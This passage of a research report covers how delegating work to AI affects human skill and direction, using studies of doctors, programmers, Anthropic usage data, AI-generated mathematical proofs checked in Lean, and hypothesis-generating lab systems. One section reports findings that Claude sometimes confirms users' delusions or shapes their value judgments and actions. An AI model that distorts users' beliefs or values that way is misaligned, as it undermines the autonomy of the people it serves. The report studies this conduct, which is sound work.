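If a competitor values a place in the final at 100 and practice gives a 30 per cent chance of winning one, practising is worthwhile as long as the burden of the effort is below 30 on the same scale. People who let AI do their practice save the effort but fail the qualifying rounds. The finalists are therefore mostly people who used AI to support their own work, while users of the open website include both groups.

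The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The AI-like pattern did not jump when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, not on the easy ones that AI was most likely to solve. Some of the pattern may therefore have nothing to do with AI. Finalists were also more likely than other users to stop practising on the site and so drop out of the analysis (43 per cent against 34 per cent). If this is taken into account, the difference between the two groups could be close to zero. Finalists also often have coaches and teammates, who may keep them practising properly whatever tools they use.

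An AI-free test would still be a useful safeguard, because it finds people whose assisted work looks good but who can't do it without AI. It does not necessarily make anyone more skilled. Yao can't tell whether the contests made people practise or selected those who would have practised anyway. The contests also test people at the start of their careers, so an employer worried about deskilling would have to repeat the test regularly, as airlines do with pilots.

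### Trainees who no longer get to practise

Programmers on Codeforces can choose whether to practise, but junior professionals may not get the chance. Matt Beane (2019) studied trainee surgeons in hospitals that adopted surgical robots. The expert now controlled the operation from a console and needed less help from the trainee. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found unofficial ways to learn. The robot did not take over the surgeon's thinking. Because trainees lost practice and experts did not, this is a case of never-skilling rather than deskilling.

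Beane sees the same risk in office work. He told Communications of the ACM that senior engineers work faster with AI, but younger workers lose the benefit of working alongside them. Garicano and Rayo's model predicts a similar loss, because seniors have less reason to train juniors whose routine work AI can do.

Some surgeons think such losses matter less than people feared. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Better technology can therefore make a lost skill unnecessary in many cases, but patients who still need open surgery need a surgeon who has practised it.

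Evidence on doctors who train with AI from the start is thin. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI later did better colonoscopies than those taught conventionally, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five randomised trials, found that inexperienced doctors are better at detecting adenomas with AI. It calls how well they perform without AI after training the priority for future research.

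### Telling loss from gain

People seem to keep or gain skill when the machine leaves them the part of the task that exercises it. Chess players still had to choose every move, while the accountants' software did the routine tasks for them. It also seems to help if people can learn from the machine's output. Call-centre staff can remember a suggested reply and reuse it, but a box around a growth marks its location without teaching the doctor how to search. Existing skill may also help, since only the better Japanese doctors improved, as did only the senior patent lawyers in the trial by Autor and colleagues. But the weaker call-centre staff and chess players gained most, perhaps because they had the most to learn from the machine.

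These are guesses from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. Most of the studies also lacked random assignment, so something other than AI may explain their results. If the detection rate at similar Polish hospitals without AI had also fallen that winter, from 28 to 25 per cent, AI could explain only about half of the six-point fall. Budzyń and colleagues had no such hospitals to compare with.

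The Polish centres assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI by date, but every doctor was exposed to AI. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI. Detecting a six-point difference four times out of five would take roughly 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and somewhat more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The four Polish centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in about three months, so such a trial is feasible, though measuring a slow loss of skill would take years.

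Employers could test Yao's explanation in a similar way. A company could tell a randomly chosen half of its trainees that they will face an AI-free test in six months, and then test everyone. If the warned trainees did better, it would be because expecting a test made them learn more. If they did no better, the test would still show which trainees could work without AI, but the company would have to find another way to help the rest.

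## Usage records and surveys on what people hand over

The studies of doctors, programmers and chess players show what can happen to people who give part of their work to a machine, but not how many people hand over each kind of work. To find that out, researchers use surveys and AI companies' records of conversations with their products. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which studies the use of its own AI, Claude, and has a commercial interest in the results.

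### Who makes the decisions

The closest match to the proposed division of labour is in the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI to read about 400,000 sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each, and judge whether the user or Claude had made them. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

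Most people who use the agent therefore seem to make most of the decisions about direction themselves. But some choices that look like execution can change the answer, as when Gao and Xiao's agents counted shares instead of dollars. A classifier could easily put such a choice in the wrong group. The study also left out sessions that run without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial part of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions.

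Users who knew their subject succeeded more often with the agent. Sessions with users rated as novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or better. Coding experience mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. This suggests that directing an AI takes a working knowledge of the subject but not mastery. However, the AI that rated expertise did so partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

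Anthropic let Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab design its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and the lab found a similar pattern. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output. But over half of the conversations involved handing over work that affects other people or is hard to undo, which earlier research had suggested people mostly kept for themselves. Even those who directed the output varied in how much of it they understood.

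The Stanford group was free to publish results inconvenient for Anthropic, but for privacy reasons it couldn't read the conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and they saw only the totals. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of conversations produced misleading categories on the private ones.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) avoids these problems by asking workers directly. It surveyed 1,106 employed American adults, drawn from a panel that represents the workforce much better than any company's users do. Workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5 per cent. They weren't necessarily careless, since someone can check a document thoroughly and find little to change. AI rarely did most or all of a task. It did so for 10 per cent of workers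 who design computer systems or software, and for less than 7 per cent of those who do each of the other nine tasks in the survey.

Scientists seem to hand data analysis to AI more than any other task. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions, though Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6 per cent of their time on it. The scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis. They may be underrating analysis, since analysts given the same data and question often reach different answers.

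### Directive and collaborative use

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types. It counts two of them as automation:

- Directive: the user asks for a finished task, such as a translation.
- Feedback loop: the user asks for a task and then for changes, such as a more casual tone.

The other three count as augmentation, or collaborative use:

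- Task iteration: the user and Claude develop the work together.
- Validation: the user asks Claude to check work they have done.
- Learning: the user asks for an explanation.

In November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations with Claude were collaborative and 45 per cent automated, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The collaborative share on Claude.ai reached 53 per cent in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it much more directively. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months gave it fewer directive tasks than newer users did. They may have learned to collaborate, or people who preferred to delegate everything may have stopped using Claude.

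These shares are a weaker measure of human direction than they seem. Someone who tells Claude to translate a contract has already made the important decisions. ATV user who asks Claude what to study and then discusses its suggestions for an hour counts as a collaborator, but may have let Claude choose the goal.

How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. As more people move from chatbots to agents, they may give up decisions without choosing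 to.

Students hand over some of the thinking that directing AI requires. Anthropic's 2025 report on university students sorted what Claude did for them using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts up to creating something new. The most common were creating, at about 40 per cent of conversations, and analysing, at about 30 per cent, both near the top of the ranking. But these figures describe only Claude's part of the work, so they don't distinguish a student who asks for an analysis of a poem in order to argue with it from one who copies it out.

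The June report is slightly more encouraging. Explanations were the main output in 20 per cent of coursework conversations, compared with 9 per cent of work conversations, and asking for explanations was associated with better results in most of the experiments.

### Handing over beliefs, values and actions

People can also let an AI shape what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

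They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts their beliefs. It might pressure them to put economic needs above nature, which distorts their value judgment. Or the person might value the forest but ask the AI to write their public comment, which then fails to express their view.

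A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. Claude rated each conversation that passed an initial screening as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. The table shows the rates for severe potential from a summary of the study, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*. It also shows how often conversations contained signs that a distortion had actually happened.

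| What may be distorted | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude for moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column probably understates the harm, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote did return, and said things like "it wasn't me". Even at these low rates, an AI with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

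Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest share of any topic, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. The software figure is less reassuring about technical work than it seems, because the initial screening removed purely technical conversations and the rating guide treated help with technical tasks as no threat to a user's control of their actions. The results would probably miss a scientist who let Claude decide how to count borderline tumours. The ratings are also rough. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

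In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, probably because many of those users expressed regret. People can therefore notice that they have sent the wrong message more easily than they can notice that they believe something false.

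Training AI on such ratings could make the problem worse, and Mitchell and colleagues have a similar fear about approvals people give when tired. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

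### Fear of losing skill, and the feeling of learning more

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and asked for examples of how they used AI at work. The workers described spending less effort on doing tasks and more on checking and overseeing the AI. Those who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less, which fits the experiments in which people followed confident wrong answers. But people may trust AI most with easy tasks that need little thought, so the survey doesn't show that trust made them think less.

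In a 2026 survey of American clinicians, 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skill. The survey shows how seriously they take the risk, but the colonoscopy studies are better evidence of whether it is happening.

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users of Claude and linked their answers to their usage records. Sixty-eight per cent said they learned more with AI, and 57 per cent said it made their skills more valuable. Those who delegated the most reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else.

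People are poor judges of their own skill, so although heavy delegators would presumably have noticed a quick and obvious loss, they could have missed a subtler one. The Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and the AI evaluator METR found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped them up. People may also feel they are learning because they meet more new topics, even as they forget how to do the work they handed over. Anthropic accepts that its data do not rule out such losses. The survey also missed people who had given up on Claude, and about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics.

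### Anthropic's own staff

Some of the most detailed self-reports come from people who build AI. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents reported using Claude in 59 per cent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent of it. Some took "fully delegate" to mean handing over work that needed no checking, while others included work that needed light oversight.

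Staff preferred to delegate tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to check, and kept high-level design for themselves. Between February and August 2025, however, design and planning grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the tasks they gave to Claude Code.

Several engineers worried that relying on Claude would erode the coding skills they need to supervise it. Anthropic calls this version of Bainbridge's argument the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever but dangerous, and said only an experienced person would recognise the danger. Others were relaxed, including one who admitted to losing skill but thought it could come back if needed. Some kept in practice by occasionally solving problems without Claude.

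The survey probably overstates enthusiasm for Claude, because answers were not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that sells it, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Their worries are more credible, since employees of that company had little reason to invent them.

Staff have since handed over far more. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". People still mostly chose the goals, and Anthropic considers choosing goals the work where Claude is furthest behind them.

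The most recent study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees had begun building tools to monitor the agents. Such tools can make oversight manageable, but people then see only what the tools select. Managers were also giving more weight to judgment and less to technical expertise when they hired, and junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. The senior engineer who felt safe delegating to Claude in 2025 had learned to judge code by writing it "the hard way", and fewer newcomers now get the chance to do that at Anthropic.

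## AI-produced proofs and the human role in mathematics

AI has taken over more of the execution in mathematics than in any other field. Etingof and Gerovitch report in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for an experiment or a person. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), this gives AI companies an almost unlimited source of feedback for training their models.

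Three results from the autumn of 2026 show how people and AI have divided the work:

- Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers.
- Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network.
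- Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published faster algorithms for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Minimum spanning tree | 3SUM and shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Riemann posed it and Alpöge took it up | Computer scientists, decades ago | Computer scientists, decades ago |
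| Who found the main ideas? | Claude, with Alpöge steering | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude |
| Who checked the result? | Volunteers with proof-checking programs | The three authors | Claude, using Lean, and the two authors |
| Who understands it? | Nobody from end to end | The three authors | The two authors, and others who have rewritten the proof |

### How people and AI shared the work

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the library contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to explain them.

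Alpöge had wanted to work on the problem since he was a student. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which uses polynomials with repeated zeros to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge saw how two ideas from an easier problem might combine, and he steered Claude towards a setting where they could. He credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. From then on Claude outpaced him, partly because the argument moved into areas of number theory he didn't know well. The project took about six weeks.

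His direction seems to have mattered a great deal, but he had prepared for this problem for years, and he can't yet explain the resulting proof from end to end.

People contributed less to the minimum-spanning-tree algorithm. Computer scientists already had an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, removed the randomness. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. This almost reverses Licklider's plan, in which people had the ideas and computers did the routine work. Before the end of the month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another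 paper written with AI help, cited the result.

The 3SUM result best shows what people can add afterwards. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduces this to about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The result matters because computer scientists had assumed that no such improvement was possible and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard.

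Claude discovered the algorithm. It computes only the required entries in a large table of products by running Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm without the steps those entries don't need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. They simplified Claude's proof, removed its reliance on random choices, added missing citations and extended it to more problems. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

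Vassilevska Williams then tested how useful her group's earlier work was. Her student Shyan Akmal had written up the group's failed attempts in 2023. She gave his notes and two published papers to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are weaker than the internal model that found the proof. Both completed the first main step in less than half an hour and the second in about 45 minutes or less. Without the notes, each model failed at the first step in all three attempts.

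This is some evidence that people who have struggled with a problem know things that help them direct an AI. The evidence is limited because she ran each model only once with the notes, and by then she knew which papers to attach. Akmal never published the notes, and the internal model had apparently found the proof without them, so such hints may become less useful as AI improves.

### What a Lean check guarantees

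*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, regardless of how the proof was found or how badly it is written.

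In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers report four checks on Alpöge's library:

- Statement: the Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- Compilation: dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Match: two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
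- Validity: several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

The volunteers used several checkers because any one of them could have a bug, as Lean itself did earlier in the year. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists a checker that checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need more than five years without a break. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check a proof from Anthropic's model. This matters little, since the checking programs produce the result and other people can run them too.

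People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Writing this in Lean with a, b and c as "natural numbers" could produce a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as properly written, though it would never accept a proof of it.

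An expert would notice this error in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, which is reasonable but not the certainty people expect from Lean.

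The formal theorem can also differ from the theorem in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily believe that Lean had checked the title's claim.

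Checking a proof can also take more computing power than most mathematicians have. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, and Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to check them. He could do so only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

Verifying a theorem in Lean doesn't explain why it is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them. Mathematicians have always relied on theorems they hadn't studied, but someone else had studied them.

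Lean also can't distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one. Alpöge had Claude draft a version of his proof in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem was that a number other than one half must be either more or less than one half. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard relates a more serious example from Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. An elliptic curve's "rank" measures how rich its supply of solutions is. When people found a curve of rank 29, they also gave a geometric explanation. The new curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations, and Scholze said that mathematicians had not really learned anything from them.

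Some AI enthusiasts want to formalise all known mathematics as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is by Lean experts who like the idea but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. The simple-groups example suggests one way this could happen. If thousands of theorems depend on a definition that nobody has checked, a mistake in it would mean that many of them are about the wrong thing, even though every proof is valid.

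### The four-colour theorem

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have accepted proofs that nobody could check by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer then showed, case by case, that the map couldn't contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

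Many mathematicians disliked the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem because the computer's part was too long to check by hand and explained little. But people had designed the strategy, and anyone can learn it without reading the cases the computer checked. A mathematician asked why four colours are enough could describe the whole argument and say exactly which part to take on trust. Others later formalised the theorem, which settled any remaining doubt about the cases.

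The unread part of the Riemann proof contains new ideas as well as routine cases. Alpöge can describe the general approach, so the difference is one of degree, but he has said he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He expects others to simplify it enormously and plans to write it up properly.

The line count makes the problem look worse than it is. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, even though people had understood a proof since the 1990s. Much of Alpöge's library may likewise be standard mathematics written out in tiny steps, with the new ideas in a small part that someone still has to find.

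The 3SUM result shows that people can understand a strategy they didn't design, since two experts learned Claude's strategy well enough to improve it. Human direction therefore depends on whether people can grasp the design afterwards. The 3SUM strategy was easier to grasp because the argument was fairly short and used a 1982 algorithm that specialists already knew. The Riemann proof draws on many parts of number theory, and few people know them all.

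### Choosing problems

All three results answered questions that people had chosen long before AI could help. Thousands of published papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof would clearly be worth having. Someone who gives an AI a famous old problem is relying on generations of experts who have already judged it worth solving. These successes therefore don't show that people can keep setting good new questions once AI does the proving.

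Twenty-five Fields Medallists fear that AI will solve mathematical problems without giving people the insight and training that used to come from solving them. Tao (2026), one of the 25, published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, three days after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. The years people spent finding answers also taught them to ask new questions. The medallists also fear that a flood of true statements "could destroy fertile ground".

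The Leiden Declaration, published three months earlier and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, is more concerned with who will choose the research questions. As technology companies get more involved in research, questions may get priority because AI can handle them rather than because experts judge them important. The declaration calls for public research laboratories that don't depend on industry for money or management.

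Heidari and Mohseni want a named researcher to be accountable for every question pursued. OpenAI's 722 papers show why this might matter. Each names only "OpenAI" as its author, so a reader can't tell who thought the question was worth asking.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that the medallists' objections "will not age well". What counts as understanding has changed before. The original proof classifying the finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages over several decades, more than any one person could fully absorb. He thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret an AI's proof, and sees nothing necessarily wrong with that.

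Whether the mathematical community can keep up depends on how fast the proofs arrive. OpenAI's models took three hours on average for each result. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each paper, the 722 papers would take 1,444 weeks, or about 28 years of one person's work. If 300 specialists shared them, each would need about five weeks. The community could manage that once, but if OpenAI released as many papers every month, those 300 people would have no time for anything else, including choosing what to work on next.

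Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful. They argue that mathematicians will still have to formulate and prioritise questions even if AI no longer needs help with proofs. They concede that AI may eventually become better at this too, but say mathematics would still exist to expand human knowledge and understanding, not only to produce theorems. Like Heidari and Mohseni's argument, this will persuade only people who already value human understanding.

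Scott Aaronson's view is often quoted as the bleakest. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again, and he wrote that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems. The results since September strongly support him. But his remarks are about proving theorems and don't address whether people are needed to choose questions or train students, so someone could accept them and still agree with Etingof and Gerovitch.

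The history of 3SUM somewhat supports the medallists' fear. The problem looks like a small puzzle, and nobody would have cared much about it in isolation. It became important because, from the 1990s on, researchers proved that many problems in geometry and elsewhere were at least as hard as 3SUM. Proving these connections showed them that the question was a good one. If an AI had proved them and filed them among thousands of other results, people might not have noticed the pattern. Dewey's point that people work out what is worth wanting while they work on the means seems to apply even in pure mathematics.

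Alman and Vassilevska Williams proposed new research directions after working through Claude's proof. People can evidently still find new questions by studying an AI's answer, at least if they know the field as well as these two do. Both learned the field before AI could do the work for them, so their example is better evidence about today's experts than about future ones.

None of the three results shows that AI can pose worthwhile questions. Claude must have chosen a great many intermediate goals on the way to the Riemann hypothesis, but those served a goal that Alpöge had already set. Computers have suggested conjectures since at least the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed statements about networks. Mathematicians found some of them interesting enough to prove, but people decided which ones deserved attention. Researchers could test current AI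 by mixing its questions with new ones from mathematicians, asking experts to rank them without knowing their source, and checking several years later which ones had led to new mathematics.

### Training the next mathematicians

Supervisors often suggest problems to students mainly to develop their skills, according to the medallists' declaration. This gives mathematics an advantage over the firms in Garicano and Rayo's model, where seniors train juniors in return for useful work. A supervisor who doesn't need the answer can still set a problem that an AI could solve in an hour.

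The student also has to think the effort is worthwhile. Buzzard knows a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof until ChatGPT solved it on the first attempt, which made the student wonder what the point of it all was. He also knows a postdoctoral researcher who was thinking of leaving mathematics. At Berkeley, the mathematician Ken Ono told about 150 students and staff that the profession students were preparing for might not exist when they graduated, and the audience responded with anger and frustration.

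These stories are evidence about morale, not skill. The two may be connected, because people who see no reward for effort are likely to practise less, as Yao's model of programming contests predicts. Much of the reward in mathematics comes from publishing new theorems, which AI can now produce faster than any student.

Etingof and Gerovitch would therefore change what mathematicians are rewarded for. They want universities to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability, and to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work in hiring and graduate education. They also outline research laboratories where people think together and use AI while checking its output carefully. The oral examinations resemble Heidari and Mohseni's proposal and seem the most practical of these ideas, but they would take up much of senior mathematicians' time when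 they also have more AI proofs to read.

The declarations offer less on training. The Leiden Declaration warns that the harm often falls mainly on students and people early in their careers, but its recommendations deal largely with disclosure, credit, publishing and funding. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) doubts that the profession was doing well before AI arrived, and replies to the medallists that mathematics has not nurtured its students and ideas with the care they describe. If he is right, returning to the old system would not be enough.

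None of these writers measured whether students who use AI become worse at mathematics. The closest evidence is the trial with Turkish school pupils, but doctoral research is very different from school mathematics. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics can pledge to do research entirely without AI, but those who do would make a poor comparison group because they probably differ from other mathematicians in many other ways, including how much they enjoy working things out for themselves.

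Choosing which problems to work on is the skill that matters most for human direction, but ordinary exams rarely test it. A department could test it by giving its doctoral students several open questions and asking them, without AI, which they would pursue, why, and what they would expect to learn from an answer. If it did this with every year's intake, and examiners marked the answers without knowing the year, it would have some idea after five or ten years whether its students were getting worse at choosing problems.

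## Who chooses the next experiment in laboratory science and AI research

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Someone therefore has to choose the few experiments worth running, and that choice is a large part of directing research.

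Scientists choose at three levels:

- Overall aim: what the research is for, such as treating a kind of leukaemia.
- Research question: what they try to find out, such as whether a particular drug could work against it.
- Next experiment: what they do on Monday morning, such as testing that drug on four kinds of leukaemia cell.

*TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes "strategic taste" (which mountain to climb) from "tactical taste" (how to climb it). People who expect judgment to remain with humans often don't say which level they mean, and AI has reached some levels much sooner than others.

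### Co-Scientist and Robin

Two AI systems that propose hypotheses appeared in the journal Nature in May 2026. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, describes how each works. Google's Co-Scientist is a team of AI agents that develops hypotheses in several steps:

1. Researchers set the objective.
2. Agents search the scientific literature and specialist databases and propose hypotheses.
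3. Agents criticise the proposals, compare them and refine the better ones, while a supervising agent coordinates the work.
4. Researchers decide which proposals to test, and test them.

In one project, researchers asked Co-Scientist, an AI system, for possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. It proposed existing medicines and other compounds, and the researchers tested some of them on four leukaemia cell lines and one non-cancerous cell line. The compound KIRA6 worked best against one leukaemia line and less well against two others. The researchers chose the aim, picked which of the AI's suggestions to test, did the lab work and interpreted the uneven results.

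An earlier study of liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, tested 25 drugs on small laboratory-grown models of the liver. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that affect how cells regulate their genes, and two of them significantly reduced scarring. This result is encouraging, but three drugs are too few to show how well Co-Scientist chooses drugs.

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, does more of the work. It proposes a hypothesis, suggests an experiment, interprets the data and uses the result to form a new question. Researchers used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. After the researchers ran initial experiments, it recommended measuring which genes were active in cells treated with the compound Y-27632. The measurements showed increased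 activity in ABCA1, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells. Robin then identified two more drug candidates, one of which, ripasudil, also increased ABCA1 activity.

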